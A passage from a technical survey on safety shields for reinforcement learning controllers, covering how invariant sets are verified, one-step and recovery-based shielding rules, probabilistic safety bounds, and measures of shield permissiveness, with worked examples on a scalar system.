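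Schäfer and colleagues start with a set computed for the linearised system. They increase its volume by repeatedly solving a convex program that rescales the set's generators without changing their directions. The same program computes an action for each generator, and the controller combines these actions using the weights λ that describe the current state. The calculation accounts for bounded disturbances, limits on states and actions, and the system's behaviour between measurements, which a check at the sampling instants alone would miss.

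During this search, the program only approximates the reachable sets. A separate algorithm then tries to prove invariance by computing sets guaranteed to contain every reachable state and checking that the system returns to the zonotope. For the pendubot, a two-link pendulum with a single motor, the search converged but this final check never succeeded, so the method returned no verified set, although the approximate calculation had indicated that one was available.

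On a laptop, the whole procedure took 3 to 8 seconds for systems with two state coordinates, 63 seconds for a pole on a cart, and 124 seconds for a chain of ten masses connected by springs and dampers, which has twenty coordinates. These times exclude converting each program into the solver's format. On a system with two coordinates, the zonotope had 14% more volume than an ellipsoid from an earlier method. The authors planned to release the code in AROC, a public toolbox for controller synthesis.

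### Neural certificates

A neural network can represent sets with much more complicated shapes. One network learns a Lyapunov or barrier function, often while a second learns the controller. Training only makes the required condition hold at the sampled states, so a verifier must then prove it everywhere else. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) requires, as for the ellipsoids above, that V decrease in one step from every relevant state in a sublevel set.

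The verifier divides the region into boxes. It computes bounds on the network's output for each box, and splits the box if the bounds are too loose to tell whether it passes. In the scalar system with u = −0.7x and no clipping, the next state is 0.5x. Let V = x² and take a box from a to b, with both positive. The next value of V is at most b²/4 and the current value is at least a², so the box passes if b < 2a. Eight boxes cover the range from 0.01 to 1.43, but no finite number of boxes reaches zero, because V doesn't decrease at the equilibrium.

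*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) deals with this by leaving out a small sublevel set around the equilibrium. Invariance can still be proved, because V may rise inside the small set as long as no state there can leave the large one in a single step, which is much easier to check.

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use linear functions as bounds, which are tighter than the constants in this example. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) compares this approach with solvers that reason about the network's formulas symbolically. The linear approach was substantially faster on identically trained networks and could handle much larger ones. The number of state coordinates remains the obstacle, because more coordinates mean more boxes. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov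 Sampling* reports that loose bounds make formal verification hard to scale even with the strongest tool. Its alternatives for larger systems rely more on testing and less on proof.

### Sets learned from data

All these proofs need a model, but Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, need only part of one. They assume a known limit on the disturbance and a known list of nonlinear functions that may appear in the dynamics, but the matrices that multiply these functions are unknown. From a recorded run with sufficiently varied inputs, they compute a controller and prove that a given flat-sided set is robustly invariant under it. The run must have at least n + N + 1 steps, where n is the number of coordinates and N is the number of nonlinear functions. The guarantee is deterministic, but it depends on the list being complete.

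Hashimoto and colleagues look for the (N, ε)-probabilistic sets defined earlier in systems with random transitions. They assume a linear MDP, in which the probability of landing in any region is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action, with unknown weights. The machine itself need not be linear.

For a chosen set Ω inside the safe set, the method works backwards from step N, where the probability of being in Ω is one for states in Ω and zero elsewhere. At each earlier step, it uses regression on recorded transitions to estimate how likely the system is to remain in Ω under each action, subtracts a margin for statistical error, and selects the action with the highest result. It then keeps the states whose resulting probability is at least 1 − ε. With confidence η, the true probability is at least 1 − ε for all of these states. They become the new Ω, and the process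 repeats until no more states are removed.

The guarantee holds for an Ω fixed before seeing the data. The final Ω depends on the data, so it is only a candidate and needs a separate certificate. The same problem arises when one batch of rollouts both shapes a set and tests it. The theorem also requires independent data for each backward step, but in the shield, Hashimoto and colleagues reuse the accumulated data and update the set as learning continues. They describe this version as a practical template motivated by the theory and do not claim the theorem's guarantee for it.

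Continuous states make the proof harder still, because the calculation runs on a grid of points and has to allow for what happens between them. A finer grid reduces this allowance but has more points, and their number grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions.

### Whether a stronger proof means a smaller set

If a proof shows that an ellipsoid is invariant, every rollout that starts in it will stay inside, so the ellipsoid also passes any sampling test on the same model. With the shape, controller and model fixed, the largest size that passes the proof therefore cannot exceed the largest size that would pass sampling. It may be smaller, because an ellipsoid can pass sampling and still fail the proof.

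This reasoning compares two tests of the same candidates, so it does not apply when a better proof technique makes new candidates available. In the scalar system under u = −0.7x, a proof that requires the controller to stay within its limits covers only |x| ≤ 1.43, while a proof that includes the clipping covers |x| ≤ 5. Both proofs are complete, but the second gives an interval three and a half times as long. That interval is also longer than |x| ≤ 4, which the doubling algorithm found by sampling.

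Crude treatment of nonlinear terms has a similar effect. Suppose that a controller turns some system into

x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) − x(t)³

A proof that treats the cubic term as a disturbance of unknown sign requires 0.9r + r³ ≤ r, which holds only up to r = 0.32. But the cubic term pulls the state back towards zero, and a proof that uses its sign works up to r = 1.38, the true limit. Modares and colleagues keep the nonlinear terms in their invariance conditions for this reason. With the same prescribed shape, they certify sets up to 4.1 times larger than those certified by a method based on Lipschitz bounds.

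*Computing Robust Control Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Systems Using Polynomial Controller Synthesis* (Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) gives the most informative comparison. It replaces the linear approximation in the earlier zonotope method with a polynomial one and lets the centre of the set move. The number of generators and the type of controller stay the same, and both versions end with the same kind of formal check. The new sets were larger in all nine test systems, by factors from 1.06 to 1,009. For the pendubot, where both versions now passed the final check, the factor was 126. The table gives the results for chains of masses. The per-axis ratio is the n-th root of the volume ratio, and the times are averages for solving one optimisation program.

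| Coordinates | Volume ratio | Ratio per axis | Polynomial, seconds | Linear, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 6 | 156 | 2.3 | 19.1 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 247 | 2.0 | 76.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1,009 | 2.0 | 128.5 | 1.9 |

Schäfer and Althoff conclude that the polynomial version becomes more beneficial as the number of coordinates grows. The gain in volume does grow, but the gain per axis stays close to a factor of two from four coordinates onwards, while the extra solver time keeps increasing. With ten coordinates, the polynomial version took about eleven times as much solver time as the linear one, even though it solved only four programs and the linear one solved 25.

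The developers of the new methods reported these results and chose the baselines, so the exact factors may not carry over to other systems. The results still refute the general claim that a stronger proof must give a smaller set. A small verified set can result from a loose bound, an unsuitable shape or a weak controller, and in each case an engineer can enlarge the set without giving up the proof.

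Systems with many coordinates may still require too much computation. Many of these methods also assume smooth dynamics, which a machine that makes and breaks contact with the ground may not have. Yun and colleagues therefore prove invariance only for their small base set, an ellipsoid under a linear controller, and use reinforcement learning to train the backup policy that returns the system to it.

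## How a shield uses the set to decide who acts

A shield can use a verified set in two ways. The one-step rule keeps the system inside the set. The recovery rule lets the system leave as long as the backup policy can bring it back, so a small set can let the system operate safely in a much larger region. Below, S is the verified set, π is the learned policy and b is the backup policy.

### The one-step rule

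The shield predicts where the proposed action leads and passes the action if

f(x, π(x), w) ∈ S for every w ∈ W

Otherwise it applies b(x). This is the rule that Bastani and colleagues associate with the Simplex architecture.

If S lies inside the safe set, is invariant under the backup policy b, and contains the initial state, then the system stays safe. Suppose the learned policy has acted before a given step. The shield passed its most recent action, so the next state was in S. Only the backup policy has acted since then, and it keeps the state in S. If the learned policy has never acted, the backup policy has kept the state in S since the start.

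In the scalar system without disturbance, let the backup policy be u = −0.7x, clipped to the limits ±1, and let S be |x| ≤ 1.43, the interval in which no clipping occurs. At x = 1, a proposed action of +0.2 would lead to 1.4, which is inside S, so the shield allows it. An action of +0.3 would lead to 1.5, which is outside S, so the shield applies the backup action −0.7 instead and the state goes to 0.5.

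### The recovery rule

Under the recovery rule, the shield simulates one step with the proposed action and then up to N steps with the backup policy. If this run reaches S without leaving the safe set, the current state is recoverable and the shield passes the action. For a car, the shield checks whether the car could still brake in time after the learned policy drives for one more second.

The proof is almost the same as before. The backup policy takes control after the learned policy's last action, so the real system follows the run that the shield simulated. That run is safe until it reaches S, and the state then stays in S.

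Let R_N be the set of states from which the backup policy b alone reaches S within N steps without leaving the safe set. The recovery rule allows an action exactly when the next state is in R_N. Like S, R_N is invariant under b, because if b needs k steps to reach S from some state, it needs only k − 1 from the next, and if the state is already in S, it stays there. The recovery rule is therefore the one-step rule with R_N in place of S. The shield tests one state at a time, so it does not need to compute R_N in advance.

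In the scalar system, the backup policy applies its strongest correction whenever |x| > 1.43. Each such step multiplies the distance between |x| and 5 by 1.2, so R_N is the interval

|x| ≤ 5 − 3.57/1.2ᴺ

| Recovery steps N | Limit on \|x\| | Share of the maximal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.02 | 40% |
| 5 | 3.56 | 71% |
| 10 | 4.42 | 88% |
| 20 | 4.91 | 98% |

At x = 3, for example, a proposed action of +0.5 leads to 4.1. The backup policy needs eight steps to return from there, so a shield with N = 10 passes the action. A proposed action of +1 leads to 4.6. The return then takes 13 steps, so a shield with N = 10 rejects the action, while one with N = 20 passes it.

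More recovery steps can't make up for a weak backup policy. If the backup policy never pushed harder than 0.5, it could not bring the state back from 2.5 or beyond, and R_N would stay below 2.5 for every N.

### Known, deterministic dynamics

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed the recovery rule for systems with known dynamics and no disturbance, where the robot also knows the obstacles' locations. With these assumptions, one simulated run is enough to determine whether the shield can allow an action.

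The simplest S contains only equilibrium states, such as a walking robot standing still. Under the one-step rule, that robot would never move. If the shield allows recovery, the robot can run as long as it can always come to a safe stop. It doesn't have to complete the stop, because the shield returns control to the learned policy as soon as a proposed action passes the check.

The backup policy has two parts. A recovery policy drives the system to an equilibrium, and an equilibrium policy holds it there. Bastani trains the recovery policy by reinforcement learning, starting from states that the learned policy visits. Both the recovery policy and the learned policy are neural networks, but the proof needs no assumption about the recovery policy. If the recovery policy is poor, more simulated runs fail and the shield overrides the learned policy more often. A run that succeeds in simulation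 will also succeed in reality, because the dynamics are known and deterministic.

An exact equilibrium is not enough for an upright pole, since the slightest disturbance makes it fall. For such systems, Bastani replaces each equilibrium with an ellipsoid that a linear controller keeps invariant, and finds the ellipsoid's size with a sum-of-squares program. The motion of a pole on a cart does not depend on where the cart is, so a single ellipsoid can be shifted to any cart position.

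The check adds time to every step. Bastani and colleagues later measured this for a pole on a cart, where using 100 recovery steps raised the time per action from 0.2 to 36 milliseconds. A shield can stop a slow check early and treat it as a failure, because the backup policy can always take over safely from the current state.

A fixed backup policy may also undo progress on the task, for instance by stopping a car that could have steered around an obstacle. The proof also holds for other choices, since any action that leads into R_N keeps the system safe. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) uses a local planner to look for safe recovery actions that also earn reward, then trains the learned policy on the planner's recovery plans. Banerjee and colleagues bound the reward lost through imperfect recovery, and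 the bound shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead. The method still assumes known, deterministic dynamics.

### Random disturbances

With random gusts, the same action may be recoverable in one simulated run and not in another. Let w be a particular sequence of N + 1 disturbances, and call x recoverable under w if the run with those disturbances reaches S safely after the learned policy's action. A state x is ε-recoverable if

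Pr( x is recoverable under w ) ≥ 1 − ε

At step t, the shield lets the learned policy act if the state is ε_t-recoverable, and otherwise applies the backup policy. Bastani and colleagues and Goodall and Belardinelli both prove a theorem of the following form. If the system starts in S, S lies inside the safe set, and S is invariant under the backup policy for every possible disturbance, then

Pr( some state up to step T is unsafe ) ≤ ε_0 + ε_1 + … + ε_T

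For the proof, let F_t be the event that the learned policy acts at step t and the disturbances that follow would prevent the backup policy from returning safely to S. The shield lets the learned policy act only when the chance of this is at most ε_t, so Pr(F_t) ≤ ε_t. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the events F_t happens is at most ε_0 + … + ε_T, even if the events are related. So with probability at least 1 − (ε_0 + … + ε_T), none of them happens. In that case, as in the earlier argument, the backup policy has been following a run that returns safely to S since the learned policy last acted.

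Goodall and Belardinelli give a shorter proof, but it contains a slight error. They state that the chance of returning to S is at least 1 − ε_t at every step, but an unlucky gust during a recovery can lower that chance for the rest of the recovery. The theorem still holds because ε_t already accounts for the possibility of such a gust.

Their definition of a recoverable state also has a gap, because it allows the visit to S to occur at the current state, before the learned policy acts. Take S as |x| ≤ 4 in the scalar system, with N = 10. As the earlier example showed, u = +1 at x = 4 makes failure by step 12 unavoidable. The definition still counts x = 4 as recoverable, because it is in S and the next ten states are safe. Bastani and colleagues require the visit to S to come after the learned policy's action. Goodall and Belardinelli's algorithm also avoids the problem, since it tests whether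 the last predicted state is in S.

The theorem leaves open how to divide the total risk among the steps. Any constant tolerance eventually makes the bound useless, because the sum keeps growing. To cover an unlimited number of steps, Bastani and colleagues use

ε_t = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

These tolerances add up to ε over all steps. Goodall and Belardinelli print the formula without the factor 6, which makes the total ε/6. That is still valid but stricter than necessary.

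### Checking recovery by sampling

Li and Bastani assume known dynamics and random disturbances with a known distribution. Their backup policy plans a path to an equilibrium and corrects deviations from that path. To check recovery, the shield simulates it many times, fits a box around the simulated deviations at each step, and checks that every box lies inside the safe set and that the last box lies inside S.

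A recovery of 20 steps has 21 boxes, including the first. If each box misses the real state with probability at most 1%, the probability that at least one misses is at most 21%. Keeping the total at 1% would require each box to miss at most about 0.05% of the time. Li and Bastani's guarantee also covers only one control step at a time, because their disturbances may be unbounded and a large one could occur at any step. To save time, they compute the boxes once from a fixed starting state and reuse them elsewhere, which they acknowledge breaks the guarantee.

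Bastani and colleagues check the simulated recoveries directly and let the learned policy act only if all of them succeed. They assume that disturbances are bounded and come from a distribution they can sample. Sampling can let a state that isn't ε_t-recoverable pass by luck. They limit the probability of this to δ_t at each step and choose the δ_t to add up to δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the shield's own random samples, the probability of an accident is then at most ε.

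The shrinking tolerances are hard to achieve by sampling. With ε = δ = 0.05, the check at step 200 would need about 18.5 million simulated recoveries. Bastani and colleagues expect practical shields to use constant tolerances, and their experiments use 59 samples per check, enough for a tolerance of 5%. Over 200 steps, the union bound then adds up to 1,000%, so it gives no guarantee for a whole run. Their shielded systems had no accidents in the tests on the pole and a simulated bicycle, but the theorem does not guarantee this result.

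### Dynamics learned from data

Goodall and Belardinelli assume that the engineer already has a linear backup policy and a set that is invariant under it, so some knowledge of the system has to come from outside their method. They don't assume that the dynamics are known, and they allow for sensor noise.

Their shield learns the dynamics with one Gaussian process per state coordinate, which predicts how much that coordinate will change in one step, given the current state and action. A Gaussian process bases its prediction mainly on past observations of similar states and actions, and returns a mean and a variance. The variance is larger where there are fewer observations nearby.

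Predicting one step ahead is simple because the shield has the proposed action and a measurement of the current state. The second step is harder because it starts from an uncertain state. The exact distribution after that step is usually not Gaussian, so the shield approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, a method called moment matching. The mean and covariance have exact formulas when the backup policy is linear, but a neural backup policy would generally require sampling.

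For each step t, the prediction has a mean μ(t) and a covariance matrix Σ(t), which define the ellipsoid

(x − μ(t))ᵀ Σ(t)⁻¹ (x − μ(t)) ≤ z²

The ellipsoid extends z standard deviations in each direction. The learned policy may act if all the ellipsoids up to step N lie inside the safe set and the last one lies inside S.

A smaller tolerance requires a larger z but no extra samples. At step 200, the tolerance that required 18.5 million simulated recoveries corresponds to z = 4.8. But the shield then relies on the Gaussian approximation far out in the tails, where accidents happen.

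The theorem therefore also assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz, that the model's uncertainty estimates cover its real errors with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the true distributions are close enough to Gaussian that skewness and similar features don't matter. The second assumption can fail early in training, and Goodall and Belardinelli report some accidents before the model was well calibrated.

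They tested the third assumption by drawing 5,000 points from the model at each predicted step and checking their skewness and kurtosis. Most predictions for the pole on a cart passed. In the tasks with obstacles, every prediction from step 12 to step 20 failed, though the deviations were small and a test with so many points can detect small deviations. The test provides little information about the tails, because with the z = 3.82 that Goodall and Belardinelli use by default, on average only a third of a point out of 5,000 would fall beyond the ellipsoid in any given direction if the distribution were exactly Gaussian.

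### What 3.82 standard deviations cover

Goodall and Belardinelli say their ellipsoids enclose the state with probability 1 − ε_t, or 99.99% by default. They choose z from the one-dimensional normal distribution, where a value exceeds the mean by more than 3.82 standard deviations only 0.0067% of the time. In several dimensions, however, the state can leave the ellipsoid in many directions, so the ellipsoid contains less of the distribution than the same z would give in one dimension.

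| State coordinates | Probability inside the ellipsoid, z = 3.82 | z needed for 99.99% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.4% | 4.85 |
| 11 | 80% | 6.11 |

This matters less than it may seem, because the shield only needs the state to satisfy the constraints, and it can do so outside the ellipsoid. Take a single flat constraint, aᵀx ≤ b. The quantity aᵀx is a single number with a one-dimensional Gaussian distribution, however many coordinates x has. Its mean is aᵀμ and its standard deviation is √(aᵀΣa). The largest value it takes anywhere in the ellipsoid is

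aᵀμ + z√(aᵀΣa)

If this is at most b, the constraint fails only when aᵀx is more than z standard deviations above its mean. For z = 3.82, the probability of failure is at most 0.0067% in both four and eleven dimensions. Each flat constraint, considered individually, therefore holds at the stated level.

A recovery has to satisfy many constraints, though, and the proof has to add up their failure probabilities. For the pole on a cart, the safe set has four flat sides, two for the cart's position and two for the pole's angle. A 20-step recovery therefore involves 80 checks, with a total failure probability of up to 0.53%, compared with the stated tolerance of 0.01%. Over a 200-step episode the total exceeds 100%, so this calculation doesn't support the reported safety bound of 98%.

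The real probability is probably much lower, because most predicted states are far from most of the constraints. The problem is also easy to fix by dividing the tolerance of 0.01% among the 80 checks, which raises z from 3.82 to 4.71 and makes the ellipsoids about a quarter wider. The sides of S need a share of the tolerance as well. A longer recovery then requires a slightly larger z, although Goodall and Belardinelli write that the choice of N does not affect their safety proof.

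### When the set is not invariant

All of these proofs end with the backup policy controlling the system inside S. If that policy can fail there, the shield will allow actions that lead to an accident, and the calculated ε will not include that risk.

Suppose an engineer accepts |x| ≤ 5.06 as control invariant for the scalar system without disturbance. The true limit is 5, so the system is bound to leave the safe set from 1.2% of the states in this set, and a test with 256 rollouts can miss these states. Now let the learned policy always propose u = +1, starting from x = 0 under the one-step rule. The state rises to 1, 2.2 and 3.64. The shield rejects the next proposal, and the backup policy brings the state down to 3.37. On the fifth step, u = +1 leads to 5.04, which the shield accepts even though it is in the failing 1.2%. The backup policy can no longer stop the rise, and the system leaves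 the safe set at step 32.

The failing share can't be added to ε because a learned policy does not visit states uniformly. If an engineer could show that the whole set is invariant with probability at least 1 − η, the total risk would be at most ε + η, with η counted once because the shield uses the same set at every step. Rollouts from random starting states do not provide such an η.

Another mistake is to verify only that some policy can keep the system in S, when the proof requires the backup policy to do so. One of Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks has a vehicle on a straight road with a speed limit of 0.01. They take all speeds up to the limit as the invariant set, reasoning that some action can always slow the vehicle down. With their published constants, the strongest braking reduces the speed from 0.01 to 0.009 even in the worst gust. But their linear backup policy brakes much more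 gently, so the same gust would raise the speed to 0.0109. They observed no violations in this task, but the theorem does not apply to it.

The obstacle tasks have a related problem. The shield checks that a moving point can stop without hitting anything, and assumes that it then stays there. But the backup policy controls only the point's speed, so random gusts make its position drift. With the published constants, the drift of a point that starts at rest has a standard deviation of about 0.04 after the 40 steps of the recovery check and 0.13 after the 200 steps of an episode. A point that passes the check may therefore still drift into the obstacle later in the episode. A backup policy that also corrected the position would avoid this.

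The theorem requires S to be invariant for every possible measurement error, but Goodall and Belardinelli model sensor noise as Gaussian. As with Gaussian gusts, no bounded set in the scalar system would then be invariant. An engineer can avoid this problem by assuming a limit on the errors and adding to ε the small probability that an error exceeds it.

### When the prediction is wider than the set

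A verified set can also be too small for the shield to use. In the scalar system, let S again be |x| ≤ 1.43, and suppose the predicted state at the end of the recovery has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The whole interval from μ − 3.82σ to μ + 3.82σ must fit inside S, so σ can be at most 0.37 even in the best case, μ = 0. If σ is larger, the shield can't certify any state or action, not even an action of zero at the equilibrium, which is the same action the backup policy would propose there.

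A longer recovery doesn't help because each step adds new uncertainty, even as the backup policy halves the deviation near the equilibrium. If the added uncertainty has standard deviation s, the total standard deviation settles at about 1.15s. Once s exceeds 0.32, no long recovery can pass the shield's check, however close to the equilibrium the system starts.

With several coordinates, the last ellipsoid has to fit inside S in every direction. If S is a box around the equilibrium that extends h_i to each side along coordinate i, the condition at the equilibrium is

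z√Σᵢᵢ ≤ h_i for every i

A box that is too narrow in one coordinate therefore blocks the learned policy everywhere, even if it is wide in all the others. In Goodall and Belardinelli's tasks, sensor noise alone gives the first ellipsoid a half-width of 0.0038 in each coordinate. The backup policy may reduce this uncertainty during the recovery, but model errors add to it. This may be one reason their shield for the hopping robot, which had a very small verified set, overrode the learned policy at every step.

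The system remains safe in this situation if S is truly invariant, because the backup policy stays in control. The backup policy's runs also provide data about the dynamics near the equilibrium. If the uncertainty comes mainly from a lack of data, the predictions will narrow and the learned policy may eventually be allowed to act. If it comes from gusts or sensor noise, more data will not help, and the engineer needs a larger verified set or a backup policy that holds the state more tightly.

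## What permissiveness means and how it is measured

Permissiveness is the share of the safe actions proposed by the learned policy that the shield lets through. A shield that always applied the backup policy would be safe but not permissive, because the learned policy would never act. Determining which actions are safe requires the maximal control invariant set, which is the largest control invariant set inside the safe set.

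### The least restrictive shield

Call the maximal control invariant set C*. In a state x in C*, an action is safe if every next state it could produce is also in C*. Oh and colleagues call a shield perfect, or least restrictive, if it meets two conditions in every state of C*:

- Whatever the learned policy proposes, the action that reaches the system is safe.
- If the proposed action is safe, the shield leaves it unchanged.

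In the scalar system without disturbance, C* is |x| ≤ 5, so the least restrictive shield passes u whenever |1.2x + u| ≤ 5. It passes every action when |x| ≤ 3.33. At x = 4 it passes the actions from −1 to 0.2, and at x = 5 it passes only −1.

C* contains every state from which a policy can keep the system safe forever. An action that can lead out of C* therefore carries some risk of failure, whatever the controller does afterwards, so a shield that guarantees safety can allow only actions that are certain to keep the system in C*.

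Researchers who work with finite models use other names for the same idea. Könighofer and colleagues call the set a winning region, and *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) calls this kind of shield minimally interfering.

The two conditions do not specify which action replaces an unsafe one. One least restrictive shield may apply the backup policy and another the nearest safe action, and the system will behave differently under each.

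A single largest control invariant set exists because the union of control invariant sets is also control invariant. No such result holds for shields that allow some risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measure permissiveness by the set of policies that a shield never alters. They prove that for any tolerated failure probability strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems in which no shield can both keep the failure probability within that limit and leave every acceptable policy unaltered.

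In an example from Heck and colleagues, the system moves with equal probability to one of two states, each with a harmless action and a fatal one. The tolerated failure probability is 50%, so a policy may take the fatal action in either state but not in both. The shield observes only the state the system reaches, so it cannot distinguish these policies. If it allows the fatal action in both states, it breaks the limit, and if it forbids the action in either one, it alters an acceptable policy. They therefore settle for shields that cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. A system can have many such shields, none more permissive than the others.

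### The theorem that safety need not cost reward

Oh and colleagues prove that a least restrictive shield does not lower the reward an agent can earn, provided that the agent trains and operates under the same shield. Many researchers assume that shields do lower this reward.

They compare two problems. In the first, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted return

E[ Σ γᵗ r(x(t), u(t)) ], with 0 < γ < 1

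among policies that have zero probability of ever failing. In the second, the agent has no safety constraint, but the shield φ is part of its environment. When the agent proposes a, the system receives φ(x, a), and the reward is the one for the executed action.

The theorem has three parts. First, training in the second problem is safe, whatever the learning algorithm proposes. Second, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems with discounted, bounded rewards also converges on the second problem. Third, if a policy's return is within ε of the best in the second problem, running that policy through the same shield in the first problem gives a return within ε of the best safe policy's return.

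The theorem assumes that C* is closed and not empty, that every training run starts in it, and that the dynamics and rewards do not change over time. The rewards must be bounded, and a fixed least restrictive shield must exist.

The main step of the proof compares the Bellman equations of the two problems. A Bellman equation expresses the best return V(x) from a state through the best return from the next state, x′. For the first problem it is

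V(x) = max over safe actions u of { r(x, u) + γ E[V(x′)] }

and for the second it is

V(x) = max over all actions a of { r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E[V(x′)] }

The shield's output φ(x, a) is always a safe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it, so both maxima are over the same values. Since γ is less than 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the best returns are equal. Once the shield has filtered a policy, that policy also executes the same actions and earns the same rewards in both problems, so the result extends to policies that are only nearly optimal.

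This result applies to the end of training and does not bound how long training takes. It preserves convergence guarantees that an algorithm already has, such as those for tabular Q-learning, but training a large neural network usually has no such guarantee. The theorem also requires the shield to stay fixed. Goodall and Belardinelli's shield learns its model of the dynamics during training, so its decisions change as data arrive and the theorem does not cover that period.

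Training without the shield and adding it afterwards is not covered either. A policy trained this way may keep proposing actions that the shield rejects, and Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the system then oscillated between the two controllers.

### A test with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium. In Goal, a car drives to a fixed point while avoiding four pillars. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle. A square wall surrounds the car in both tasks, and crossing it or hitting a pillar is a violation.

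The maximal set for this car is unknown, and the car's observations contain 72 numbers in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many for a grid. The researchers therefore trained neural networks to estimate which states are safe and to act as a backup policy, and built two shields from them. The value-based shield relies directly on the network's safety estimate. The rollout-based shield uses the recovery rule with up to 100 recovery steps, and counts a recovery as successful if the car slows almost to a halt without an accident.

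For comparison, they trained the same learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), without a shield and ended each episode at the first violation. They also tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits expected cost. Each method ran with five random seeds. The table ranks the results after 100,000 training steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle.

| Method | Violations, Goal | Violations, Circle | Return, Goal | Return, Circle |
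|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | none | none | similar to SAC | highest |
| Value-based shield | fewer than SAC | fewer than CPO | similar to SAC | similar to SAC |
| SAC, no shield | second most | most | similar to both shields | below rollout-based |
| CPO | most | second most | lowest | lowest |

With much longer training, CPO caught up in Goal and reached about the level of SAC in Circle. Its networks had 64 units per layer, while the other methods used 256, so its slow start is weak evidence against constrained methods in general.

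The results show that a shield can prevent every violation in these tasks without reducing the return. They do not test the theorem directly, because neither shield was least restrictive. The theorem also does not explain the higher return in Circle, since it guarantees only a return that matches the best safe policy's. Training with the rollout-based shield also converged faster in Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because an unshielded agent often hits the wall when it tries to go faster, while the shielded agent spends that time on useful driving. The value-based results are somewhat optimistic, because Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds on the same tasks and used the best one.

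### What a smaller set can cost

The proof uses C* only to decide which actions are safe. If the shield instead uses the one-step rule with a smaller set S that the backup policy keeps invariant, the same argument shows that training can reach the best return among policies that keep the system in S. With the recovery rule, the larger set R_N replaces S. The theorem does not bound the difference between this return and that of the best safe policy.

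How much reward the agent loses under a more restrictive shield depends on the task. Suppose the reward in the scalar system is −(x − 3)², so the agent should hold the state at 3. The action u = −0.6 keeps it there, and the least restrictive shield allows that action. Under the one-step rule with |x| ≤ 1.43, the agent can get no closer than 1.43 and loses about 2.5 points at every step. If the target were 1 instead, the same small set would not reduce the reward, because the agent could reach 1 from zero in one step and stay there.

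### Four measures and how they disagree

The most common measures of permissiveness are the share of the safe region that the shield certifies, the share of actions it allows, the intervention rate and the lost return. The table gives these measures for two shields for the scalar system without disturbance. Both shields use the one-step rule and the backup policy u = −0.7x, clipped to ±1.

| Measure | Small set, \|x\| ≤ 1.43 | Maximal set, \|x\| ≤ 5 |
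|---|---|---|
| Share of the maximal set certified | 29% | 100% |
| Actions allowed at x = 1.4 | 37% | 100% |
| Actions allowed, average over the shield's own set | 76% | 83% |
| Actions allowed, average over \|x\| ≤ 5 | 24% | 83% |
| Overrides in 100 steps from x = 0, if the policy always proposes +1 | 66 | 89 |
| Reward lost per step, target x = 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Reward lost per step, target x = 1 | 0 | 0 |

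The certified share should be measured relative to the maximal set. Relative to the safe set, |x| ≤ 10, even the least restrictive shield would score 50%. For most real machines the maximal set is unknown, so researchers may have to compare the certified set with the range of states the machine uses, as Goodall and Belardinelli do for the hopping robot. In high dimensions, volume also exaggerates how much smaller the certified set is than the maximal set. A box that reaches 90% of the way to the limit along each of eleven axes has 31% of the full volume.

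The share of allowed actions varies from state to state. At x = 1.4, the state would drift to 1.68 without control, so the small-set shield requires u ≤ −0.25, which leaves 37% of the range from −1 to 1. At x = 0, it allows every action. The two shields look almost equally permissive when each is averaged over the states it certifies, at 76% and 83%. The difference appears only when both averages cover the same states. This measure also weights all actions equally, although a task may depend on a few of them.

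The intervention rate is the easiest measure to record, but it depends as much on the learned policy as on the shield. A policy that often proposes unsafe actions triggers many overrides even under a least restrictive shield, which rejected 89 of 100 proposals in the table. The rate can also be zero under a very restrictive shield if the policy proposes only conservative actions. For example, neither shield ever intervenes if the learned policy proposes u = −0.7x from a state in the small set.

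The more permissive shield can intervene more often, even with the same policy and starting state. With the small set, the backup policy halves the state at each override, and after two overrides the shield can accept another +1. With the maximal set, the state climbs close to 5, where the strongest correction barely exceeds the system's own drift. The shield may then have to override up to 16 proposals in a row before it can accept another.

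*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares shields by their filter-inactive sets, the states where the shield leaves a given controller's action unchanged. It states that a larger set means fewer interventions. This is true for any fixed collection of states, but the example shows that it can fail over a run, because the shield also affects which states the system visits.

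Training does not necessarily lower the intervention rate either. In the problem that Oh and colleagues analyse, all proposals that the shield turns into the same action earn the same reward, so an optimal agent may keep proposing unsafe actions and let the shield correct them.

Lost return is the most direct measure of what users care about, but calculating it requires knowing the best return that any safe policy could earn, which researchers usually have to estimate from other trained policies. If training under the shield goes badly for an unrelated reason, the shield will look more restrictive than it is.

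### Measuring restrictiveness by sampling

A shield can also estimate at run time whether an override is necessary. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) proposes a shield that predicts the next state under the proposed action and then draws N random sequences of later actions. If at least one sequence keeps the system safe and ends in a known control invariant set, such as the states in which the robot stands still, the shield passes the proposed action and stores that sequence as a backup. If every sequence fails, the shield follows the backup it stored earlier.

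They call a shield ε-restrictive if it overrides an action only when

Pr( a randomly drawn sequence is safe ) ≤ ε

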